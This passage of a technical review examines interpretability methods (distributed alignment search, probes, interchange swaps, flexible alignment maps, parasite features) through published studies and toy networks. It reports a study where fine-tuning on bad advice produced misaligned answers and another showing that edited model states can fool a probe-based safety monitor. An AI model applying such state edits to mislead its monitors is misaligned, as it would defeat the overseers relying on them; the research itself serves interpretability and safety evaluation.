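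The choice of baseline also matters in the study's comparison of three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. Fine-tuning had shifted their states in similar directions, with an agreement score of 0.90. The chance level for unrelated directions was 0.014, but random weight changes of the same form as those from fine-tuning scored 0.11. The agreement is about 64 times the first baseline and about 8 times the second, which is more realistic.

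The study then tested the persona subspace by deleting it from the model's states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Without any deletion, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time, as judged by another language model. Deleting the persona subspace reduced the rate to 0.0 percent, while the rate was 27.5 percent when a random subspace of the same dimension was deleted instead.

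This control is limited because a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than a thousandth of a state's squared length, while the persona subspace may contain much more. The study did not test a random subspace that contains as much of the squared length as the persona subspace. Deleting the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, and its score for following the training examples fell from 0.902 to zero. The deletion may therefore have prevented the broad misalignment by blocking the bad training altogether.

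Conversely, adding the persona subspace's direction to the original model made it give misaligned answers. Their share rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent as the strength of the addition increased, and at least 98 percent of all answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. The control used only one random vector, but it shows that the length of the addition alone can't explain the result.

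Together, the two interventions show that the persona directions affect misalignment, but they cannot establish that the directions represent persona rather than some related variable. The subspace seems to matter less once a model has learned to be misaligned. Deleting it while an already fine-tuned model generated answers removed only 36 percent of the misalignment (confidence interval 17 to 52 percent).

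### When a probe and a causal search disagree

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) compared two methods on the same task, whereas the preceding comparisons used one method on several tasks or behaviours. The task was to answer questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?", which Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 42 percent of the time.

A linear probe in layer 1 decoded the day of the year with an R² of 0.98. Deleting the directions the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about the same as deleting random directions. Deleting a four-dimensional subspace of the same layer, found with a version of DAS, reduced accuracy to zero.

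They call the mean principal angle between the two subspaces the *readout–mediator angle*. It was 88 degrees, and random two-dimensional subspaces would give about 88.3 degrees in states with 2,304 entries:

**expected angle ≈ arccos √(k/d) = arccos √(2/2304) = 88.3°**

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe is no closer to the model's computation than a random direction. They found the same pattern in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and on single-digit addition and a task about positions on a line. They also found that a probe could decode dates from an untrained network with an R² of 0.956, so decoding can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about dates.

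Their explanation is that the methods optimise different things. If Σ is the covariance of the states and c is their covariance with the variable, the best linear probe has the direction Σ⁻¹c. Deletion has the largest effect, to a first approximation, along the top eigenvector of

**G = average of g gᵀ**

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the state. The probe's direction depends on how the states vary with the date, and the deletion direction depends on how sensitive the output is to each part of the state. Nothing in general makes the two agree.

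The angle is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the two-neuron AND network from the first section, a probe for p finds the direction (0.94, 0.34), and swapping along it gives an IIA of 100 percent. The output score is the sum of the neurons, so its gradient is always (1, 1), and G gives the direction (0.71, 0.71). The two directions are 25 degrees apart even though the network uses p exactly as the causal model predicts. A search for the most damaging deletion finds what the output depends on most, which may be a mixture of variables.

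The same problem affects the date experiment, because Fadnavis and colleagues found their subspace by searching for directions to delete, not by training on interchange interventions. They describe the search as minimising the task's loss during deletion, which would favour directions whose deletion does little harm to performance, but their theory and results fit a search for directions whose deletion does the most harm. Either way, the search used no causal model to predict how the number of days should change after a swap.

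It is therefore unclear whether the four-dimensional subspace encodes durations. Deleting it raised the negative log-probability of the answer by 69. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a value of only about 12.5 per token, so the deletion probably did more than remove information about the duration. The sparse-autoencoder features closest to the subspace in layer 1 respond to forms of "to be", which suggests that the subspace encodes something about the question's grammar. However, accuracy fell 12.6 times as much as it did on average for 240 prompts unrelated to dates, so the damage was not completely general.

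The experiment shows that Gemma can answer without the directions the probe reads, but Gemma could still be using the day of the year from other directions that contain the same information. An interchange intervention would test this more directly. We could replace the end date's value with one from ten days later and check whether the answer increases by ten.

Fadnavis and colleagues also argue that probes make unreliable safety monitors. They changed Gemma's states so that the four-dimensional subspace moved by the equivalent of 71 days, while the probe's error stayed below six days. They designed the change to restore the probe's original reading, so the result shows that someone who can edit the states could mislead a monitor. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would fail in ordinary use.

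### Small transformers with known variables

In a language model, no one knows in advance how many variables there are or whether they should have separate subspaces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Transformers learn factored representations* by training small transformers on sequences generated from five separate random processes. Each token stood for one of 432 possible combinations of the five processes' outputs. The transformers received only the tokens, not the separate outputs, and had to predict the next token.

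Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state, and two numbers describe what can be inferred about it from the past tokens. If a process is always in one of three states, for example, these could be the probabilities of the first two, because all three add up to one. The network could represent each process separately, which would take two dimensions per process and ten in total. It could also represent all five jointly, which would take 242 dimensions, one fewer than the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states.

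If the processes are independent, both descriptions give equally good predictions. The probability of a combination is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the ten numbers determine all 243 combined probabilities. If the processes depend on each other in ways that the tokens don't reveal, the ten numbers lose information.

The trained networks used the smaller description when the processes were independent. About ten dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in their states, while the joint description would have needed 135. The states in the main experiment had 120 entries, too few to hold the full joint description, but larger networks with 480 entries gave similar results.

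Shai and colleagues report that each of five processes had its own two-dimensional subspace, or plane, and that these planes were orthogonal. Random planes in all 120 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal, so a more informative comparison is with random planes in the ten dimensions that contain nearly all the variation. Two of those would have an expected overlap of 2/10, or 0.2, and the five planes are much closer to orthogonal than that.

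This supports the assumption in DAS that separate variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, at least for variables that are independent in the data. But orthogonal subspaces don't prove that variables are independent. When Shai and colleagues introduced dependencies that the smaller description couldn't capture, the networks still learned the smaller description first and added dimensions later in training. A network may therefore represent two variables in orthogonal subspaces even when doing so makes its predictions worse.

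### When shared geometry means a shared mechanism

A high overlap shows that two subspaces share directions, but networks may use those directions differently. Suppose we lower the threshold in the AND network from 1.8 to 0.3. The network now computes OR, because its score is positive for every input except (false, false). The direction for p is the same in both networks, so the overlap is 1 even though they compute different functions.

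To support a claim of shared mechanism, researchers need to move a value from one task to another and correctly predict the result. The swap from "6 + 8 =" to a months question meets this standard, because the prediction of "February" depends on later layers using the addition prompt's sum as if it came from the months question. The swap therefore shows that the two tasks use a common code for the sum. The evidence that they also compute the sum in the same way comes from the 28 neurons.

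Deleting a subspace provides weaker evidence, because two behaviours may depend on different things in the same subspace. In the refusal experiments, deleting one category's subspace could affect another category even when their subspaces hardly overlapped.

Gemma's text subspace transferred poorly to images, which is evidence against the model using identical directions for both. A rotation related the two subspaces, which showed that they still arrange numbers in a similar way, but not that Gemma performs the rotation itself. To show that, researchers would have to find the weights that convert one code into the other, or show that the later layers use both.

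## Can a swap succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use?

If we move a value from one input to another and correctly predict the output, we have good evidence about the network, but the prediction can be right for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap can change the output through a pathway that carries no information about the variable on ordinary inputs. They call this an interpretability illusion.

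### How two inactive directions combine

Suppose a state has two coordinates and the output equals the second one. The base state is (0, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). The first coordinate varies with the input but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call its direction *causally disconnected*. The second can affect the output but doesn't vary with the input, so its direction is *dormant*.

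| What the swap replaces | Added to the base state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate along (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

Only the diagonal direction has an effect. The base and source differ by 1/√2 along it, entirely because of the first coordinate. Moving the base state that far along the diagonal adds 0.5 to both coordinates, including the one the output depends on.

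For a direction at angle α to the first axis, the output changes by cos α × sin α times the difference in the first coordinate. The change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search optimized to change the output will tend towards an equal mixture of the two directions.

In a slightly larger example from Makelov and colleagues, the swap succeeds completely. The network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output equals x. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as a causal model that copies x predicts. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But the second number is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so the network never reaches this state without the swap.

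### Why MLPs are prone to this

A transformer's MLPs contain many causally disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The matrix's *null space*, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Suppose one part of a network writes a variable to the residual stream and a later part reads it. An MLP between them also receives the variable, so its hidden activations vary with it, partly along directions in the null space of the MLP's output matrix. Because that matrix has full rank, there are also hidden directions that write to where the later part reads. DAS can combine a direction of each kind into one where a swap succeeds, even if the MLP has no role in the task. Makelov and colleagues expect most MLPs in this position to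 contain such a direction.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2

Their main experiment used *indirect object identification*. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name (first or second) to the residual stream at the last token. Heads in later layers read this position, attend to the other name and copy that name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little.

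Makelov and colleagues used this position as the causal variable. The source sentence had the same names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John". They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

They then split each direction into a part that the next step of the computation can read and a part in that step's null space. For the MLP, the next step is the output matrix. For the residual stream, they used the weights with which three of the later heads read the position.

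Besides IIA, the table gives the percentage by which the swap reduced the correct name's logit advantage over the other name. A value above 100 percent means that the other name had the higher logit on average after the swap.

| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
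| MLP: null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: null-space part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results resemble the two-coordinate example. Swapping along the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, but swapping along only its null-space part or only its readable part has little effect, and swapping the whole state has no useful effect. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75 respectively, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts.

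In the residual stream, the readable part keeps most of the effect. Swapping along the learned direction again has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, but a learned part can have a larger effect for reasons other than an unused pathway. Makelov and colleagues also computed, without using DAS, the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues identified wrote different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders.

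Overfitting can't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. The result also doesn't depend on using a single direction. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62 percent of the preference. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its directions into a readable part and a null-space part and swapped all 200 parts, the swap removed only 17 percent. The larger swap had less effect because it replaced the two kinds of direction separately, as swapping the whole plane does in the two-coordinate example.

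In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the preference than the direction in the trained MLP did. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network, not on anything it has learned.

### Factual recall and rank-one edits

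The second experiment used GPT2-XL, a larger model, and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS searched for a direction in an MLP whose swap would make the model give the second fact's answer for the first subject, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps often succeeded, but swapping the whole MLP state or only the readable part of the direction had almost no effect.

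These swaps are closely related to a method for editing facts called ROME, which changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. This is a *rank-one edit*, since everything it adds to the output is a multiple of a. The two interventions change the MLP's output as follows:

**change from a swap along v = (vᵀ(source − base)) × Wv**

**change from a rank-one edit = (bᵀ base) × a**

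A weight edit with the rank-one term abᵀ can match the effect of any swap on a given base input if a is the change the swap makes and b is chosen so that bᵀ base = 1. For example, suppose a network's output is the second of two coordinates, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (2, 0). Swapping the component along the diagonal changes the base to (1.5, 0.5), so the output becomes 0.5. Changing the output weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) also gives 0.5 on the original base, because the output now depends on the first coordinate, which the network used to ignore.

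Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse and approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part of the direction, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase.

This helps explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. The edit achieves its purpose of changing the model, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

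### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that even a faithful direction can have a large component in a later layer's null space. Earlier layers determine how a network's states vary, and this variation can include directions that a later layer ignores.

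The two-neuron AND network shows that the part of a direction that does not affect the output can even be necessary for a swap to succeed. The output depends only on the sum of the neurons, so part of the direction for p lies in the null space. Without that part, the swap replaces the whole sum, including q's contribution, and the IIA drops from 100 to 75 percent, the same as with no swap.

This network does use p, so the effect disappearing when the null-space part is removed doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. Makelov and colleagues also checked how much each part varies with the input. In the AND network, the readable part varies with p, but in GPT-2's MLP, the readable part distinguished the two name orders much less clearly than the null-space part did. Wu and colleagues reply that such correlations are weak evidence about causes.

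Their own counterexample uses the network that copies x. They take the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and calculate that its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), produces only 20 percent of the full effect. However, they use this vector at its original length of 0.45, while the swap formula requires a length of one. They write that rescaling it would make the shortfall larger, but rescaling removes it. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, matching the source.

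The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, passes the test in the same way. The network has only one output, so both directions have the same readable part after rescaling. The example therefore still supports a weaker version of the objection, because the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Both papers also show that the distinction depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of them, the network computes x − x + x. Replacing either the first x or the last one with the source's value gives the right output, so Wu and colleagues regard both as correct causal descriptions of the network. Makelov and colleagues answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they think would give a less useful explanation because attention heads and MLPs usually do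 different things.

### Are the experiments convincing?

Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2 percent a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 answers more than 90 percent of these prompts correctly. They point out that the other measure can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, a swap that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference for that name.

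GPT-2's preferences were much stronger than this. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 percent of it would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads normally supply the position together. But the swap rarely changed the answer, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have mistaken this direction for the position variable.

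The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this tests only a trivial causal model, which returns the source's answer, and that many directions could satisfy it by overfitting. Makelov, Lange and colleagues partly agree in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), the conference version of the original paper. They report that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply.

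Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on names. Their best IIA was 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP's hidden activations, almost the same as before. Within layer 8, IIA rose from 11 percent at the layer's input to 48 percent at the output of its attention heads and 69 percent at the end of the layer. This agrees with the earlier finding that attention heads supply the position. But each head in the layer gave 0 percent on its own, which suggests that the information is spread over several heads.

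### What is the disagreement about?

The two groups agree on most of the facts. They accept the same algebra, obtain nearly the same scores, and expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common. It is still unclear how large the effect can become when researchers train DAS on many examples and test it on new ones. The indirect object experiment used this setup and showed a partial effect, but the nearly complete successes came from single pairs of facts.

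The main disagreement is about what it means for a network to use a subspace. Under one meaning, a network uses a subspace if swapping values there changes the output as the causal model predicts. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the copying network meets this standard perfectly. Under the other, the variable must reach the output through the subspace on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues use the second meaning, while Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case of the first as interesting "latent causal structure".

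Even the second meaning is somewhat ambiguous. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 0.5 and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 0.5. We could say that the network doesn't transmit the variable, or that it transmits the variable along two paths whose effects cancel. Ordinary inputs can't settle this, because they always change the two diagonal coordinates together.

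Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and even in an MLP with random weights. They admit they have no definition of a true explanation to judge the two descriptions against.

The first meaning is enough if the goal is to change a model's behaviour. A claim about how the model normally reaches its answers needs the second, which the evidence for the MLP direction does not establish. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through it. They also recommend checking which components write to the subspace and which read from it.

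### How often do swaps create unnatural states?

A dormant direction can have an effect only if the swap gives it a value it doesn't normally take. This puts the network in an *off-distribution state*, one it does not reach on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that many kinds of intervention produce such states, including ordinary swaps of single neurons.

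Suppose the ordinary states of a two-neuron network fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The source (1, 0) and the base (0, 1) are both on its edge. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping individual coordinates always produces an ordinary state only if the ordinary states include every combination of the values their coordinates take. A convex set of states, for example, would have to be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

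The researchers then examined three methods on language models: adding the difference between two class means, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS on the price-comparison task. They measured the *earth mover's distance* between intervened and natural states, which is the average distance one set of points would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. The researchers stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods' conclusions.

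### Harmless and harmful cases

An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if the unnatural part has no effect on later computation. For example, the state's difference from ordinary states might lie in the next layer's null space. Or a later layer might use only the sign of a coordinate. Replacing 2 with 5 then makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of the state.

The harmful cases activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The paper constructs a small network with three units, which answers "A" when their sum is positive. It has two ordinary states of class A and two of class B. The intervention adds the difference between the class means to each B state, to turn it into an A.

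| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states produce the answer "A". The first does so through unit 3, which is zero for every ordinary state, so its success doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A. When the researchers moved this state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, unit 3 switched off and the answer was no longer "A".

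A hidden pathway can also have consequences that appear only in other contexts. The researchers extended the network with a third answer, "C", and a number that represents the context. The first shifted state still gives "A" when this number is low, but switches to "C" above 0.75. The ordinary states switch to "C" only above 1.25, so an experiment that used only low values would miss the difference.

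The paper proposes a test for cases where researchers are willing to call a deviation harmless if it never changes the output:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that are closest to the patched state.
2. Use PCA to fit a low-dimensional flat surface through them.
3. Project the patched state onto this surface and subtract the result from the patched state. The difference is the unnatural part.
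4. Add this difference to many natural states and measure how much the output changes.
5. Call the deviation harmless if no change exceeds a small tolerance.

In the two-coordinate example, the ordinary states lie on the first axis and the patched state is (0.5, 0.5). Its unnatural part is (0, 0.5). Adding this to any ordinary state changes the output by 0.5, so the test classifies the swap as harmful.

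The test is approximate, because it can miss effects in contexts the researchers didn't include. Whether a deviation is harmful also depends on the claim. A deviation that cancels out before the final output doesn't matter for a claim about the output, but it could matter for a claim about the layers in between. The researchers have no general method that covers every kind of claim.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

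Instead of testing for unnatural states afterwards, researchers can discourage them during the search. The *counterfactual latent loss*, which Grant introduced with Model Alignment Search, compares each patched state with natural states that already have the intended values. If a swap should produce a state in which an amount is above the lower bound and below the upper bound, the target is the average state over prompts for which both are true. With p for the patched state and t for the target, the loss for one swap is

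**closeness loss = ½ ‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)**

The search minimises the usual DAS loss plus ε times this one, where ε sets how much closeness matters. When Boundless DAS was trained this way on the price-comparison task with small values of ε, the earth mover's distance fell while IIA stayed the same or rose slightly. The experiment required generating extra prompts, because the original dataset contained few natural examples with the required combinations of values.

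They also tested a version that compares only the coordinates assigned to causal variables. They trained a small classifier on artificial states with 18 entries, two of which determined which of ten classes a state belonged to. The distance along the relevant dimensions was 0.032 with the usual DAS loss and 0.007 with the closeness loss alone. IIA hardly changed, at 99.7 percent with the usual loss and 99.9 percent with the closeness loss.

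The benefit was clearer when the researchers trained the alignment on four classes and tested it on another four with different spacing, where the closeness loss gave a higher IIA than the usual loss. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in the distance went with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation. The runs used three different combinations of losses, so part of this relationship may come from other differences between the losses.

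A small distance doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids hidden pathways, since a slight deviation can activate a unit. The loss also penalises harmless deviations, not only harmful ones. In the two-coordinate example, however, the loss would work as intended. Every natural state there gives the same output, so a swap can change the output only by producing a state that isn't natural. With a large enough ε, DAS would find no working direction, which is the correct result for a site that doesn't transmit the variable.

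## What happens when the alignment map is more flexible than a rotation?

Rotations gave no convincing subspace for the carry in addition, possibly because the models represent the carry in a non-linear form. A researcher who suspects this can replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible *alignment map*. This is any invertible function φ that turns a state into a list of new coordinates, some of which belong to the variable:

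**patched state = φ⁻¹(φ(base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(source))**

In standard DAS, the alignment map φ multiplies the state by the rotation matrix R. A φ that can bend or stretch the space can separate variables that no rotation can, but it can also make swaps succeed for variables the network doesn't use.

### Variables on curves

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists other evidence of non-linear codes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models place numbers on a helix, and White and colleagues found that a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure better than a linear probe with the same number of parameters.

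A rotation can handle values that lie along a curve. For a circle, DAS can swap the whole plane that contains it. A preliminary blog post by jackransome, *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, gives a more complicated example from Qwen3-14B. The prompts introduce two to six people, each with a drink, and ask about one of them. A search much like DAS found a three-dimensional subspace for that person's place in the order of introduction. In this subspace, the places lie along a curve whose shape depends on how many people the prompt mentions. Swapping still changed the answer as intended 88 percent of the time, because it replaced the whole subspace.

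Rotations fail when two variables share a subspace and no linear coordinates separate them. Suppose a state's angle in a plane represents one variable and its distance from the origin another. Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 3). Replacing only the base's angle with the source's should give (0, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), swapping the second gives (1, 3), and swapping the whole plane gives (0, 3). Swapping along a tilted direction can't give (0, 1) either. A map that converts each state to an angle and a distance makes it possible to swap the angle alone, which gives exactly (0, 1) after converting back.

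Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a clearly non-linear code in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They write that they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. The case for using flexible maps in language models therefore rested mostly on a suspicion that such variables exist.

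### Any network and any algorithm

If φ can be any invertible function, a perfect IIA is no evidence at all. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer. The researchers prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding.
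3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ as a lookup table, and we can build one for the two-neuron AND network. An unusual algorithm for AND could compute a variable V that is true when p equals q, then output true when V and p are both true. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, although nothing in the network computes V.

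- Number the inputs 1 to 4 in the order (false, false), (false, true), (true, false), (true, true). Let φ turn the state for input n into (n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the input on its own, so the first can serve as V.
- Take (true, false) as the base and (false, false) as the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3). In the algorithm, V becomes true and p is still true, so the answer should be "true".
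- No ordinary state has the coordinates (1, 3), so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends them. We choose the state (2, 2), which has a score of 2.2 and makes the network output "true".
- For each of the other eleven mixed pairs of coordinates, we choose another unused state that gives the required answer.

This map has an IIA of 100 percent for V. Swapping any linear subspace fails even on the pair above, because the score stays negative whether we swap one direction or the whole state.

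The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It never runs out of coordinates or states, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many inputs. The map must contain complete information about the network's response to every state, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find such a map from limited data, or that a map it finds will work on new inputs.

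### Experiments on random networks

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps to test whether flexible maps can be learned in practice. Each layer splits the coordinates into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other, so subtracting that function undoes the layer. More layers make the map more flexible.

They first returned to the equality task from the original DAS experiments. Rotations had failed to align small random networks with this task. With the most flexible map, the IIA for a random network exceeded 80 percent. But even in a trained network, the IIA for the identity of the first object stayed at about 50 percent with this map. The researchers attribute this to the map's limited capacity, because the network's states seem to contain that information.

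The second experiment tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The causal variable was whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave it to", or ABBA. With an eight-layer alignment map applied to the models' middle layer, the IIA was 100 percent for randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two largest trained models could do the task. The map could also match the two smaller trained models to the algorithm, though less well than their randomly initialised versions.

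The fifth assumption explains how a network that can't do the task can still score 100 percent. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network must answer correctly on its own. When they differ, the swap creates a new combination of coordinates. The map can compute the right name from this combination and return a state that produces it, so the map is doing the task.

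The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 percent only later. The rotation's score tracked the model's accuracy most closely, although it was sometimes higher.

The flexible maps failed one control, with low IIA when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check for memorisation, but it doesn't rule out every spurious swap. The swap in GPT-2's MLP that worked through a dormant pathway kept its effect on new names.

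### The non-linear representation dilemma

When a rotation finds no subspace for a variable, a more flexible map may find a non-linear representation of it, but such a map may also succeed when the network lacks the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Requiring the map to be linear keeps the test from being trivial, but it assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, which the test can't check.

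The choice of alignment map affects conclusions about where a network computes something. In the equality task, a rotation's IIA dropped in deeper layers, which suggested where the network combines the two equalities. With a flexible map, IIA is nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggests a location.

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, because a complex enough probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. They tried using arbitrary tasks to control for memorisation, as CausalGym later did for DAS, and weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues think none of these methods solved the problem. The rotation's score was close to the model's accuracy during training, which inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify the inference formally. They recommend choosing the map case by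 case, and using a linear one when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard note a similar dispute in neuroscience, where researchers often fit linear maps between brain activity and computational models. Some critics consider these maps too restrictive, and others too permissive. A small extension of DAS provided evidence that linear maps can be too permissive in language models as well.

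### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a grammatical rule that no competent model of English follows: the verb should be "is" after "The man next to the counter" but "are" after "The woman next to the counter". A language model probably has one direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls the number of the verb. They asked whether an alignment map could join the two directions.

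They define the two kinds of direction as follows:

- A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs into two classes. The coordinate along it is above some positive threshold for every input in one class, and below the negative of that threshold for every input in the other.
- A *steering direction* controls the output. The model gives one answer whenever the coordinate along it is above a threshold, and the other answer whenever it is below the negative of that threshold.

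A *parasite feature* uses a discriminative direction to move states along a steering direction, although the two are causally unrelated in the network. Swapping the feature's value then makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number.

The dormant-pathway illusion is a special case in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature can occur without either condition. For example, the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its verb-number direction may be active whenever a subject is plural. The patched state can therefore be close to one that the network reaches on other inputs, so the swap is harder to detect by looking for off-distribution states.

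### Why two dimensions are enough

For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has the form

**patched state = base + (r · (source − base)) × w**

where r is the direction from which the swap reads a value and w is the direction in which it moves the base. The only condition is that r · w = 1. A rotation has the further restriction that r and w are the same unit vector.

For example, let the first coordinate of a state be −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The model writes "is" when the second coordinate is below −1 and "are" when it is above 1. The base has a masculine subject and the source a feminine one. Both subjects are singular, so let their second coordinate be −3. The base is then (−1, −3), the source is (1, −3), and the source minus the base is (2, 0).

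The best a rotation can do is swap along the diagonal. This adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, −2), so the model still writes "is". But if r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 3), the swap adds 2 × (1, 3) and gives (1, 3), so the model writes "are". This second swap uses a map that turns (x, y) into (x, y − 3x), then swaps the first of the new coordinates.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues use a map that rotates the state and then applies an invertible linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates. The rotation can place the discriminative and steering directions in the plane of those two coordinates, and the linear map can then set r and w within it. At least two dimensions are needed because stretching a single coordinate has no effect on the swap, since the inverse map shrinks it again.

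### When can a linear map find a parasite?

Their first theorem gives three conditions that are together sufficient for an invertible linear map to make swaps match the causal model perfectly: there is a steering direction, there is a discriminative direction not parallel to it, and the classes are sufficiently separated. The two directions may be orthogonal and concern unrelated concepts.

To understand the third condition, let λ be the distance a swap moves a state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. In the example, λ is 3. It has to satisfy two requirements:

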